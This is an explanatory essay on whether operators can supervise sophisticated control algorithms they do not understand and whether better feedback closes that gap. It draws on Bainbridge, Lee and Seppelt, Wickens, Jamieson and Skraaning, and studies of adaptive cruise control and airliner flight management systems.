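# Sophisticated control algorithms that operators do not understand, and whether better feedback solves the problem

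## What an operator does when an algorithm is in control

Automatic controllers run refineries, fly airliners and hold the speed of cars, usually while an operator, such as a plant technician, pilot or driver, watches over them. The operator can adjust the controller, override it or switch it off. Some controllers are simple enough that the operator can see at a glance why they act as they do. Others use a sophisticated control algorithm, whose actions depend on many variables, modes or predictions at once, so nobody can work them out from a single measurement.

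A sophisticated algorithm often controls better on its own than a simple one. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, care more about joint performance, which is what the operator and automation achieve together. They worry that an operator who cannot follow the algorithm may make joint performance worse by stepping in at the wrong moment, failing to step in at the right one, or turning the algorithm off. One proposed solution is to give the operator better information about what the algorithm is doing.

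### A loop with one measurement

The *Introduction* on FBSwiki, an online companion to a textbook on feedback, divides a control loop into sensing, computation and actuation. In a car with cruise control set to 100 km/h, a sensor measures the speed, a small computer compares the measurement with the setting, and an actuator moves the throttle. The speed changes, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call the 100 km/h the set point, the speed the controlled variable and the throttle the manipulated variable. The error, *e*, is the set point minus the measured speed.

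The simplest useful rule opens the throttle in proportion to the error. Suppose each km/h of error adds 5 percent of throttle. On a hill where the car needs 20 percent throttle to hold any steady speed, it will settle at 96 km/h, because only an error of 4 km/h produces the 20 percent. To get rid of the leftover error, engineers add a term that accumulates the error over time. As long as the car stays below 100 this sum keeps growing and the throttle keeps opening, so the speed can only settle where the error is zero. Another term looks at how fast the error is changing and extends that trend a short way ahead, which lets the controller ease off before the car overshoots. Together these make the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller:

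*u*(*t*) = *K* × [ *e*(*t*) + (1/*T*ᵢ) ∫ *e* d*t* + *T*_d × d*e*/d*t* ]

Here *u* is the throttle position, *K* sets how strongly the controller responds, *T*ᵢ sets how quickly the accumulated error takes effect, and *T*_d is how far ahead the controller projects the error's trend. The three terms in the brackets represent the present, past and expected future of the error. According to *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the textbook *Advanced PID Control*, more than 95 percent of process control loops are of this type.

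A driver who has watched the speedometer since turning on cruise control has seen nearly all the information the controller has used. This makes a single-loop controller easy to supervise, but people may still turn it off. The same textbook chapter reports that many PID controllers in industrial control rooms are in manual mode, and it attributes poor performance mainly to faulty valves and sensors, process constraints and bad tuning. An operator who turns a controller off may therefore still understand how it works.

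A multivariable controller adjusts many quantities together, often by sending set points to the simple loops below it. Some use model predictive control, which repeatedly forecasts the process with a model and computes the best permitted moves. When the controller closes a valve, an operator cannot tell why from that valve's own measurement, because the reason may be a limit at the other end of the plant or a forecast for an hour from now.

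### Supervisory control

When a computer closes the control loop, the operator's job becomes supervisory control. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) describes this as a person interpreting what is happening with a computer's help and giving subgoals to a computer, which then tries to achieve them automatically. The computer and the process form a continuous inner loop, while a much slower outer loop runs through the person. *Selecting Metrics to Evaluate Human Supervisory Control Applications* (Pina, Donmez and Cummings, 2008) quotes a definition in which the operator programs the computer only intermittently but receives information from it continually.

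Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into planning, teaching the computer what to do, monitoring it, discovering when it has failed or finished, intervening, and learning from experience. For someone sitting in front of a running process, most of this comes down to five tasks:

- monitoring the process and the controller;
- anticipating what both will do next;
- adjusting the set points and the limits within which the controller may act;
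- detecting failures, including situations for which nobody designed the controller;
- taking over, either to stabilise the process by hand or to shut it down.

Sheridan's division does not list anticipation as a separate task, but the other tasks depend heavily on it. An operator needs some expectation of the right action to recognise a wrong one, and cannot choose a new limit well without guessing how the controller will respond.

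### What the supervisor has to go on

Those expectations come from a mental model, the operator's working knowledge of how a system behaves. According to Lee and Seppelt's *Human Factors in Automation Design*, a chapter of the *Springer Handbook of Automation*, this model includes the system's dynamics, its structure and the causal relationships between its components. A driver who expects the car to slow a little at the foot of a hill and then recover has a fairly good mental model of cruise control.

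*Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* defines situation awareness for a flight crew as the ability to keep track, from one moment to the next, of what the aircraft, its systems and its surroundings are doing, and to make sense of it. An operator can know what a wide-open throttle usually means, which is part of the mental model, without knowing that the throttle is wide open now, which is part of situation awareness. The reverse is also possible.

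Control engineers use "feedback" to mean the measurement that returns to the controller, while for operators it means all the information that reaches them about what the process and the automation are doing. Automation can cut off the operator's feedback while leaving the controller's intact. Lee and Seppelt give the example of paper mills, where automation moved operators from the plant floor into control rooms and took away the vibrations, sounds and smells that many of them had relied on. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman blamed inadequate feedback, rather than automation itself, for the trouble people have with automation.

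Lee and Seppelt's main case is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground near Nantucket in June 1995. The ship had lost its satellite positioning signal, and the navigation system had fallen back on dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading. For more than 24 hours the electronic chart showed the ship on its intended course when it was actually drifting many miles off. The crew also missed other signs, including lights on the shore and changes in the colour of the water. Dead reckoning is a very simple algorithm, but the chart did not clearly show how good its position estimate was. Poor feedback can evidently contribute to an accident even when the algorithm is simple, so sophistication alone may not explain accidents that involve complex algorithms.

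Workload is the demand that an operator's tasks make on limited attention. Automation can reduce workload when it is already low and increase it when it is high, a problem called clumsy automation. Lee and Seppelt describe how an airliner's flight management system leaves the crew less to do in level flight but adds programming to the busy minutes before landing. *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* adds that maintaining situation awareness takes effort and should count as part of the crew's workload. Any plan to give operators more to look at must account for that effort.

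Trust is the operator's attitude that the automation will help achieve the operator's goals in a situation that involves uncertainty and vulnerability. People tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they don't. This causes problems when their trust doesn't match the automation's capability, which happens often because trust changes slowly. Lee and Seppelt note that after a period of unreliable behaviour, trust can stay low even when the automation is working well again. In *Automation*, Sheridan lists familiarity, understandability and "explication of intention" as components of trust, along with reliability and robustness. If he is right, operators will tend to trust an algorithm less when they can't understand it, even if it performs very well.

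### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of what automation leaves to people is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper by a psychologist at University College London. It is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge reports no experiment of her own and argues from other people's studies and from plants she knew of. Later writers on automation, including Lee and Seppelt, still start from her paper.

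Her first point is that a designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not think how to automate, often with little support for doing them. An article in Communications of the ACM describes the same pattern among people who run computer systems rather than chemical plants, and calls it the "leftover principle". As automation takes over their simple tasks, a larger share of their remaining work is complex.

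The operator meanwhile loses practice at controlling the plant by hand. Experienced process operators can move a plant to a new level smoothly and quickly with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators make the output swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argues that because physical skills decay with disuse, an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become inexperienced again, and will have to take over when something has gone wrong and the plant needs better handling than usual.

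Operators' knowledge of the process also fades, and this matters more for understanding than the loss of hand skills. People learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. In Bainbridge's view, they do not retain classroom teaching without practice because they have no framework to attach it to. She mentions a concern that the automated systems of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Even a well-trained operator needs time to catch up with the current state of the plant. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who must take over from an automatic controller in a hurry does not have that time.

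One might hope that monitoring, at least, is easy. Bainbridge gives several reasons why it isn't:

- People cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour, however motivated they are.
- A controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. If a brake on the cruising car begins to drag, the controller opens the throttle, the speedometer stays at 100, and the driver learns of the problem late.
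- A computer can weigh more factors than a person can, and do it faster, so the operator has no way to check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear what that verdict is worth.

From the last of these she concludes that if the operator must monitor the details of the computer's decisions, the computer has to make them by methods and criteria, and at a rate, that the operator can follow, "even when this may not be the most efficient method technically." Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace back through it to find where the disagreement begins.

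Bainbridge was less sure about displays. They can help by showing target values, but an operator will not watch a screen if the controller hardly ever fails. She also speculated that a display that makes everything obvious might leave the operator knowing less, since people remember best what they have had to think about. If so, better displays may not give operators the understanding they used to get from practice.

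### The tradeoff in Lee and Seppelt's chapter

In discussing automated agents, meaning automation that takes actions nobody directly commanded, Lee and Seppelt write that "more complex automation is often more capable, but less understandable." They conclude that complex automation may look superior but give worse results when a person works with it than a simpler, less capable version would.

They return to this point when discussing expectation matching, the strategy of choosing an algorithm that behaves as the operator's mental model predicts. This is close to what Bainbridge recommended, but they see drawbacks. Mental models often contain misconceptions, which the designer may then build into the machine. Even a sound mental model may produce an algorithm that performs worse than a sophisticated one. The designer therefore has to weigh the benefits of a complex control algorithm against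 the disadvantages of the operator not understanding it. The discussion ends with one sentence on feedback: "Enhanced feedback and representation aiding can mitigate this tradeoff."

Enhanced feedback here means giving the operator more information, through any of the senses, about what the automation is doing, will do next or cannot do. Representation aiding means displaying data so that the operator can see the relationships that govern the system instead of having to work them out. Both are attractive because they change what reaches the operator and leave the algorithm as it is, so a plant could keep its best controller and still have someone able to supervise it. *Design for Human-Automation and Human-Autonomous Systems*, the chapter in the handbook's later edition, still emphasizes communication and advises against "strong but silent" automation.

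In the sentence, "mitigate" means only that feedback reduces the problems caused by operators not understanding the algorithm. The remaining problems might be trivial, or they might be serious enough that the simpler algorithm is still the better choice. If feedback resolved the tradeoff, a designer could pick whichever algorithm controls best and rely on the display to make it understandable to the operator. Lee and Seppelt cite no study for the sentence itself, but earlier in the chapter they cite experiments on particular displays, along with a warning that excessive or badly presented feedback can raise workload and undo the benefits of the automation.

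## The tradeoff as an argument, premise by premise

The tradeoff that Lee and Seppelt describe is the conclusion of an argument with four premises, and any of them could fail in a particular plant or vehicle:

1. A more complex algorithm is often more capable than a simple one.
2. It is often harder for the operator to understand.
3. Operators who understand an algorithm poorly tend to disuse it (leave it off when it would help), misuse it (rely on it where it performs badly) or mishandle the events in which it needs a person.
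4. The resulting losses can exceed what the extra capability was worth.

If all four premises hold, the simpler algorithm gives better joint performance. Because the premises are qualified with "often" and "can", the argument cannot show that simple algorithms are better in general. Better feedback affects the second and third premises, but it does not help if the complex algorithm was never more capable than the simple one.

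### Complexity, observability and authority

Lee and Seppelt define complexity as the algorithm's degrees of freedom, roughly the number of things that can vary independently in its behavior. Observability is how directly the automation reveals that complexity to the operator. The second premise tends to conflate the two. The dead reckoning on the *Royal Majesty* was simple but poorly observable, and a far more complex algorithm with a good display could have been easier to supervise. But observability doesn't guarantee understanding. An operator who can see all 40 of a controller's variables may still be unable to work out why it closed a valve.

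Authority is the extent to which automation amplifies the effect of the operator's actions or overrides the actions of others. Lee and Seppelt distinguish it from autonomy, the degree to which automation acts without the operator's knowledge or without giving the operator a chance to intervene. Under "management by consent" the automation acts only when the operator agrees, while under "management by exception" it acts on its own initiative. A designer can switch a system from one to the other without changing the algorithm that decides what to do. Similarly, a program that finds targets on a screen can highlight them and leave everything else visible, or it can hide everything else. Hiding everything else gives the program more autonomy because the operator can see only what it has selected.

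Most of the relevant experiments vary how much of the work the automation takes over, and few vary how hard the algorithm is to follow. The first kind can show that operators cope badly when highly automated systems fail, but not that the algorithm's complexity was the reason.

### An invented example

Suppose a plant has to choose between a complex controller and a simple one. All the numbers in this example are invented. Let the value of a controller per week be

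*V* = *u* × *g* − *q* × *L*

Here *u* is the share of time the controller runs as intended, and *g* is the weekly gain over manual control if it always ran that way. The operator mishandles *q* events per week, and each causes a loss of *L*, in the same units as *g*.

If no events are mishandled, the complex controller has a gain of 10, but operators run it as intended only 60 percent of the time, so it yields 6.0. The simple controller has a gain of 7 and is run as intended 95 percent of the time, so it yields 6.65. The complex controller would match that at 66.5 percent use. A display therefore has to raise use by only 6.5 percentage points, about a sixth of the 40 points currently unused. If the complex controller's gain were 8, it would need 83 percent use to break even, and the same display might not be enough.

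Mishandled events raise the bar. With *c* for the complex controller and *s* for the simple one, the complex controller wins only if

*u*_c > [ *u*_s*g*_s + (*q*_c − *q*_s) × *L* ] / *g*_c

Suppose operators mishandle one event in 20 weeks with the complex controller (*q* = 0.05) and one in 100 weeks with the simple one (*q* = 0.01), and that each event costs 20. Break-even use rises to 74.5 percent. If each event costs 100, it rises to 106.5 percent, which is impossible. At that higher cost, a display that raised use of the complex controller to 95 percent would also have to cut mishandled events by almost a quarter, from 0.05 to below 0.0385 a week, for the complex controller to come out ahead.

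A display might also raise *u* and *q* together, because an operator who trusts a controller more may run it more and watch it less. The last two rows of the table show the possible effect.

| Invented case | Use of complex controller | Its mishandled events per week | Loss per event | Value, complex | Value, simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mishandled events | 60% | 0 | – | 6.0 | 6.65 |
| Display raises use | 70% | 0 | – | 7.0 | 6.65 |
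| Some mishandled events | 60% | 0.05 | 20 | 5.0 | 6.45 |
| Display raises use only | 80% | 0.05 | 20 | 7.0 | 6.45 |
| Display raises use and mishandling | 80% | 0.08 | 20 | 6.4 | 6.45 |
| The same with costlier events | 80% | 0.08 | 100 | 0.0 | 5.65 |

The complex controller in the last row would have been worth 1.0 without the display, so the display made things worse even though operators used the controller more. Anyone who judges a display by how much operators use the automation would count the display as a success.

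The formula treats every hour as equally valuable, so it overstates the complex controller's value if operators switch it off during disturbances and those are the hours when it would have helped most. It also leaves out any workload the display adds. Still, it makes some practical advice easier to interpret. Lee and Seppelt say that automated agents are most useful for simple, repetitive activities where failure has minor consequences (small *L* in the formula), and that feedback about the agent's intent becomes critical in high-risk situations (large *L*).

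### A robot that predicted its operator

Engineers usually judge an algorithm's capability by how it performs alone. This may be the wrong test for an algorithm that takes the operator's actions as input. In *Less Is More*, Chipalkatty, Droge and Egerstedt had ten people at Georgia Tech who had never controlled a mobile robot steer a small wheeled one with a joystick. They had to visit three goals in a set order, with a detour through a fourth point on the way to the last goal. The controller had the positions of the three goals, but no information about their order or the detour.

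The controller was a form of model predictive control and stood between the joystick and the robot. At each step it

- predicted the operator's next *N* joystick commands;
- computed the *N* moves that stayed as close as possible to those commands while ending at one of the goals;
- sent the first move to the robot, then started again with the latest command.

The simplest version predicted that the operator would keep giving the current command. The second fitted a linear model to the operator's recent commands and extrapolated from it. The third did the same but adjusted the horizon *N* according to how well the model had reproduced past commands. Each participant drove with all three versions and with plain manual control, in varying order.

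| Controller | Mean time to finish | Mean workload score |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes current command continues | 46.5 s | 30.7 |
| Manual control | 60.8 s | 51.4 |
| Fitted model, fixed horizon | 76.3 s | 51.4 |
| Fitted model, variable horizon | 77.1 s | 53.6 |

The workload scores come from the NASA TLX, a standard questionnaire on which a higher score means a more demanding task. The simplest controller was the fastest for every participant, and its advantage over each alternative was statistically significant for both time and workload. Participants also trusted it most. The two sophisticated versions were slower than working without assistance.

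Chipalkatty and colleagues did not measure what the participants understood, so this result resembles the tradeoff but doesn't establish it. They did not ask anyone to predict the robot's next move or explain its last one. They explain the result by a feedback loop in which the prediction changes how the robot moves, the movement changes how the operator uses the joystick, and the new joystick commands become the data for the next prediction.

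Their equations suggest how this could go wrong. For this robot, whose new position is simply the old one plus the move, the general solution in the paper reduces to

move = (goal − position)/*N* + (current command − average predicted command)

With the simplest predictor, the current command and the average prediction are the same, so the second term vanishes. The controller works out a move for each goal and picks the one closest to the command, so the robot heads straight for a goal and the joystick only determines which one. With a fitted model, the second term remains. If the operator is pushing harder and harder to the left and the model extrapolates this, the average prediction is further left than the current command, so the second term moves the robot to the *right*. An operator who felt the robot resisting would probably push harder still, which would continue the trend that the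 model extrapolates.

Such a robot would be hard to understand, but even a participant who knew the formula by heart would have had to drive one that leaned the wrong way. On this reading, the study counts against the first premise, because the complex predictors were not more capable once a person was in the loop. Relative to manual control, the simplest version saved 14.3 seconds, while the fitted model with a fixed horizon added 15.5. In the invented example, this would correspond to a negative *g*, which more use cannot fix.

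Showing participants the controller's predicted path would help separate the two explanations. If their times with the fitted models then fell below the manual time, poor understanding was probably a large part of the problem. The participants were beginners who had at most three practice attempts with each controller, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of months of experience.

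### From poor understanding to lost performance

The third premise has two steps. Poor understanding has to change the operator's trust or expectations, and that change has to affect what the operator does. Evidence for the second step is fairly good. Lee and Seppelt cite work on a route-planning aid in which the difference between people's trust in the aid and their confidence in their own ability strongly predicted whether they relied on it. The first step is harder to establish from experiments like this, since people can distrust an algorithm they understand. A later section discusses a more direct case, in which refinery operators switch off or restrict their model predictive controllers.

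Automation can also lose its advantage for reasons unrelated to understanding. In a supervisory control simulation that Lee and Seppelt mention, manual control was the better choice because the situation was changing quickly and the automation took time to engage, a delay that a better explanation of the algorithm would not have shortened.

### The lumberjack effect

Most of the experimental evidence on whether losses can outweigh gains concerns the *degree* of automation, which rises as automation takes over more of a task and later stages of it. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) gives the example of a collision-avoidance aid for pilots. At a low degree, it displays all nearby aircraft. At intermediate degrees, it displays only the most threatening one or suggests options such as climbing or turning left. At the highest degree, it decides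 that the aircraft should climb and may also carry out the climb.

Wickens argues that a higher degree of automation brings larger benefits while the automation works and larger problems when it fails. He calls this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise the 2014 meta-analysis behind this claim, which three of them co-wrote. It combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

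In the meta-analysis, the average rank correlation between degree of automation and routine performance was +0.51, on a scale from −1 to +1. The average was −0.34 for performance after the automation had broken down and −0.29 for situation awareness. Six of the experiments compared automation that only analysed the situation with automation that also chose an action. Among these, the averages were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Much of the harm seems to begin when the automation takes the choice of action away from the operator.

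These figures measure how consistently the results went in one direction, not how large the gains and losses were, because the analysis ranked conditions by whether their differences were statistically significant. They therefore can't be used to estimate *g*, *q* or *L*, or to show that losses from failures outweighed gains from routine operation, a comparison that depends on how often the automation fails. Wickens also calls the effect on situation awareness weak, though significant, and notes that the correlation doesn't prove that lost awareness caused the poor responses.

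He describes an experiment in which people at the University of Michigan operated a simulated robotic arm of the kind astronauts use, moving a payload to a target using three camera views. Some did this manually. Others had an orange line on the screen that showed the correct path, and a third condition added an autopilot that followed the line. Routine performance improved with each increase in automation. After several hours of practice and six trials in which the automation worked perfectly, the experimenters entered wrong coordinates for the seventh, so the line led into a table. The warning for nearby hazards also failed. In this trial, people with only the line did about as well as people without automation, but those with the autopilot did considerably worse, hitting the table or entering forbidden zones more often.

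The autopilot uses a simple algorithm that follows a line the operator can see. Wickens attributes the failures to complacency, meaning that people stopped checking automation that had always been right. The experiment raised the automation's authority but kept its logic easy to grasp. It supports the idea that automation can do more harm when it fails because it did more good before, but it isn't evidence that operators failed because they couldn't understand an algorithm.

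Wickens thinks a display can reduce the drop in performance when automation fails. He reports a study of 48 people with air traffic control experience who used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After a run of correct advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would have brought an aircraft into conflict with another one. Half the participants had an extra display that showed the traffic in profile, so they could see altitudes. Their routine performance was slightly better than the other group's, and the aid's first error hurt their performance much less. They also answered more questions about the state of the airspace correctly. We would expect this sort of result from Lee and Seppelt's remark about feedback. The extra display showed the traffic itself, including the aircraft that made the advice wrong, so participants could check the advice without understanding the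 algorithm that produced it.

### Nuclear operators who did not fall

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning have spent many years studying automation in simulated nuclear control rooms, and they doubt that the lumberjack effect applies there. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Across the four, routine performance was better with more automation in one experiment, worse in another and no different in two. None of the three that measured situation awareness found a loss.

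Their own results are similarly mixed. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) re-examines four earlier simulator studies. In one, automation took a nuclear plant from cold start-up to half power, and the researchers searched the records for moments when the operators had lost track of what was going on. They found 17 probable cases, had experts examine them, and concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent. In another, which automated parts of the operating procedures, routine work became more efficient and the researchers found no effect on the handling of failures, situation awareness or workload. If that holds up, the automation improved routine work without making failures harder to handle. But the participants were mostly engineers who worked alone, and Jamieson and Skraaning say their measures may not have been sensitive enough.

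The most direct test is *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020). Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, using a system that guided them through the steps with different degrees of automation. Situation awareness increased with the degree of automation. The researchers did not find the expected effects on workload or on performance in the failure tasks. They concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple laboratory tasks to complex work.

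Wickens and colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal that this was not a proper test. They had five objections:

- What failed was a valve in the plant. The procedure system itself kept working, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation.
- The measure of situation awareness asked operators how important various plant parameters were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
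- The operators' own ratings of being out of the loop did follow the pattern that the effect predicts, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these little weight.
- With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect differences in how they handled failures.
- The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it could not compare routine gains with losses at failure.

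The first objection seems the most serious. A system that keeps guiding the crew through the right steps may well leave them more attention for a stuck valve, so one would expect it to do no harm or even to help. The ratings are also awkward for Jamieson and Skraaning, whose 2018 slides mark what appears to be the same result as support for the lumberjack model. However, the reply gives no new evidence that the effect the model predicts occurs among professionals in complex work. It accepts that the meta-analysis had few studies of this kind and calls the matter open.

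So nobody has a reliable estimate of how much more often trained operators mishandle failures when automation does more for them. The dispute also provides little evidence about the second premise, because neither side varied how difficult the automation was to understand. A computerised procedure may take over many steps and still be easy for a licensed crew to follow, since they have trained on similar procedures.

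### Antilock brakes

An antilock braking system adjusts the pressure on a car's brakes many times faster than the driver could, to keep as much grip as possible without skidding. The driver doesn't tune it or approve its decisions. Lee and Seppelt class it as operational automation, which works over milliseconds to seconds and can act too fast for a person to monitor and respond to. Understanding the algorithm step by step would be almost useless in an emergency, because the car would have stopped before the driver had finished thinking it through.

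This makes the brakes an exception to the third premise as it stands. A person can rely on an algorithm they don't understand without switching it off or interfering, provided they have no part in its decisions. A driver does need to know a few things about what the system achieves, such as that it lets the car steer during hard braking, but can know them without understanding how the pressure control works.

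According to Lee and Seppelt, antilock brakes have not produced the expected gains in safety, partly because drivers who have them tend to drive faster and follow other cars more closely. Researchers call this behavioural adaptation. Lee and Seppelt report that drivers also sped up when they had systems that helped them see at night.

These drivers need not have misunderstood anything. A driver who correctly believes that the car will stay controllable under hard braking may decide to leave less room in front, giving up some of the safety margin to arrive sooner. In the invented example, *u* could be 100 percent and *q* zero while *g*, measured in safety, shrinks because the brakes now have to stop the car in less room. Whether this counts as poor joint performance depends partly on how much one values the driver's time, and other road users may value it differently.

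Lee and Seppelt cite only one source for the change in driving, and they call it one reason among others that the brakes fell short of expectations. That is weaker than saying that drivers would have been safer with ordinary brakes, so the example doesn't establish the fourth premise. It does show a loss that a display of the algorithm's workings would be unlikely to recover, and a display that made drivers more confident in the brakes could conceivably increase the loss. Feedback about the following distance or the grip of the road would be more likely to help, since the driver still controls those.

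## What it means to understand an algorithm well enough to supervise it

Unlike a driver with antilock brakes, someone who supervises an automatic controller must understand it well enough to step in when it can't cope. But a supervisor doesn't need to know everything the designers know.

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) is a convenient example. It holds a speed that the driver has set, or a gap to the car ahead if that car is slower, and it can brake only moderately. A driver understands it well enough to supervise it if he or she can do four things:

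1. name its current state ("it's following the van, not holding my set speed");
2. predict its next action ("if the van turns off, we'll speed up");
3. say why it acted ("it slowed down because the van did");
4. recognise the limit beyond which it fails ("it can't brake hard enough for an emergency stop").

These abilities make up operational understanding, and none of them requires knowing the equation that turns the gap into a throttle setting. Even the engineer who wrote that equation would lack the first ability if the car had no indicator showing what the ACC was doing. The abilities are listed roughly from easiest to hardest. A driver can read the state from a dashboard light, but has to know what causes a change to predict it. The limit is harder to learn because it may not come up in months of ordinary driving.

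### The questions pilots ask

Pilots arrived at much the same list. Wiener (1989) studied crews flying airliners with "glass cockpits", in which computers manage the flight and screens replace many of the dials. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how the automation affected workload and errors. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) quotes Wiener's summary of the three most common questions in such cockpits: "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* (Barshi, Degani and colleagues) credits Wiener and a co-author with a longer version that includes "how did I get here".

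None of these questions is about limits, perhaps because pilots ask them after something puzzling has happened, whereas knowing a limit is most useful beforehand. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) does include limits, in a hypothetical example of someone who has to supervise a coffee maker through the night. The machine would need to show its current state. The supervisor would need to know the exact sequence of states, to predict when the next change was due and under what conditions it might fail to happen. The supervisor could then set an alarm for just before each change and sleep in between.

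Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* sets a similar standard for pilots. They must know how the automation gets its information, what it controls and what its targets are, but they don't need to know the engineering in detail. This knowledge is only a framework, and pilots still have to keep track of what the automation is doing at the moment.

### Trust and situation awareness

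A passenger who sleeps through an automatic landing trusts the autopilot without understanding it. Lee and Seppelt report that trust sometimes depends on the colours and layout of an interface, which are unrelated to what the automation can do. A redesigned display could therefore increase trust without improving understanding, and an experiment that measured only trust would not detect the difference.

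Situation awareness is harder to separate from understanding. According to slides by SA Technologies, a person's goals direct their attention, affect how they interpret information, and determine which mental model is active. Operational understanding is part of that model.

One way to tell whether an operator lacks awareness or knowledge is to supply the missing fact. Suppose a driver wrongly expects the ACC to brake, and a passenger points out that it is in standby. If the driver now predicts its behaviour correctly, the driver lacked awareness, and a clearer indicator might have solved the problem. If the driver still expects it to brake, the driver lacks knowledge, and the indicator would have helped little.

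### Comparing the automation with the operator's model

There is an exact method for finding gaps in an operator's knowledge, provided the automation has a manageable number of states. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann did much of the formal work behind it. It goes like this:

1. Draw the automation as a set of states joined by arrows, and label each arrow with the event that causes the change.
2. Draw the operator's mental model of the automation in the same way.
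3. Start both diagrams in matching states, apply each possible event to both, and write down the resulting pair of states.
4. Repeat this from every new pair until no more new pairs appear.
5. Look for pairs in which the operator's state differs from the automation's.

Lee and Seppelt apply the method to ACC and call the mismatched pairs error states. Their system can be off, in standby (switched on but not controlling the car) or active. The driver moves it between these states with the buttons and the brake pedal. The system can also drop from active to standby by itself, a transition that is missing from the driver's model. This happens if keeping the gap would take more than 0.2 g of braking, or if the car's speed falls below a minimum, which is 20 mph in one of the chapter's diagrams and 25 mph in another.

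| Matching pair at the start | Event | Driver now believes it is | ACC is now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Driver presses On | in standby | in standby |
| Standby | Driver presses Set Speed | active | active |
| Active | Required braking exceeds 0.2 g, or speed is too low | active | in standby |
| Active | Driver presses the brake pedal | off, or in standby | in standby |
| Standby | ACC detects a fault in itself | in standby | off |

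The third row is the most dangerous. A car travelling at 100 km/h needs almost 200 metres to stop when braking at 0.2 g, but only about 50 in a hard stop at 0.8 g. If the car ahead brakes hard, the ACC will soon need more than 0.2 g and go into standby. A driver who believes it is still active may wait for it to brake, and at 100 km/h the car travels 28 metres each second.

The mismatch is less obvious after the driver presses the brake, which puts the ACC in standby. Pressing Resume then makes it active again, and the car may speed up. A driver who thinks braking switched the ACC off may expect the button to do nothing.

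The designer can remove the mismatch in the third row by adding a sound or light that marks the change to standby. Teaching drivers the 0.2 g rule would help less, because the ACC calculates the required braking but does not show it to the driver. A driver who knew the rule would understand afterwards why the car had stopped braking, but would have trouble recognising when it happened. The designer could also change the algorithm, for example to keep braking at its limit while sounding a warning.

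Lee and Seppelt report that similar analyses have found ambiguities in real aircraft autopilots, and that the method can suggest improvements to training materials as well as to the interface. It has two important limitations:

- Someone has to find out what the operator's model is. A designer who guesses at it may search carefully for mismatches with a model that no driver holds. Drivers may also differ, in which case each model needs its own comparison.
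- The method shows that a mismatch can occur, but not how often it does or how much harm it causes. The gap between two states may also be harmless. Lee and Seppelt's ACC has separate states for holding a speed and following a car, and whether a driver needs to tell them apart depends on what the driver is trying to do.

The method also becomes unwieldy for some sophisticated algorithms. A refinery's predictive controller may have 40 limits, each of which either constrains it or doesn't at any moment, so there are up to 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about a trillion. No operator can keep a diagram of all these in mind, so the operator's model must be a simplification, and it is hard to find one that still gives the right predictions.

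### What pilots knew about their flight computers

The mismatch in the ACC example is a case of mode confusion, in which the operator doesn't know, or is wrong about, which mode the automation is in. Barshi cites the Korean Air Lines flight that a Soviet fighter shot down in 1983. The autopilot had stayed in a mode that held a fixed heading instead of switching to the one that followed the planned route. He thinks the pilots' failure to recognise this was probably part of the cause.

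Sarter and Woods ran three studies of how well airline pilots understood the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300. Pilots can use this system at several levels. They can dial a single target, such as an altitude or heading, into a panel, and the aircraft will reach and hold it. They can also program an entire flight path through a keyboard, and the system will follow its targets in sequence. The system changes modes when the aircraft reaches a target and sometimes when it approaches a safety limit.

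The first study was a survey of 887 pilots at one airline, of whom 135 replied. Those who replied had flown the 737-300 for 944 hours on average. They rated two statements from Wiener's earlier survey of Boeing 757 pilots, and many admitted to being surprised by the automation or not fully understanding it.

| Respondents | Automation still surprises them | Don't understand some modes or features |
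|---|---|---|
| All | 67% | 45% |
| Previously flew a glass cockpit | 42% | 11% |
| No previous glass cockpit | 72% | 54% |

Wiener's figures for pilots with more than a year on the 757 were about 55 and 20 percent. Only 15 percent of pilots replied to the later survey, and those with an experience to report may have been more likely to reply, so its percentages may not hold for the whole airline.

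The pilots' descriptions of particular incidents are more informative. Fifty-four reports were about the system rejecting what pilots typed, mostly because the airline was using three versions of the software with different formats. These reports have little to do with understanding the control algorithm. Another 38 concerned the logic of the mode that controls climbs and descents. In 25 of these, pilots said they could not see how the system calculated its path, so they sometimes couldn't anticipate or understand what it did. A further 28 described mode changes that nobody had commanded. For example, if a pilot selected too steep a climb and the airspeed left its permitted range, the system switched to another mode and the rate of climb could change dramatically.

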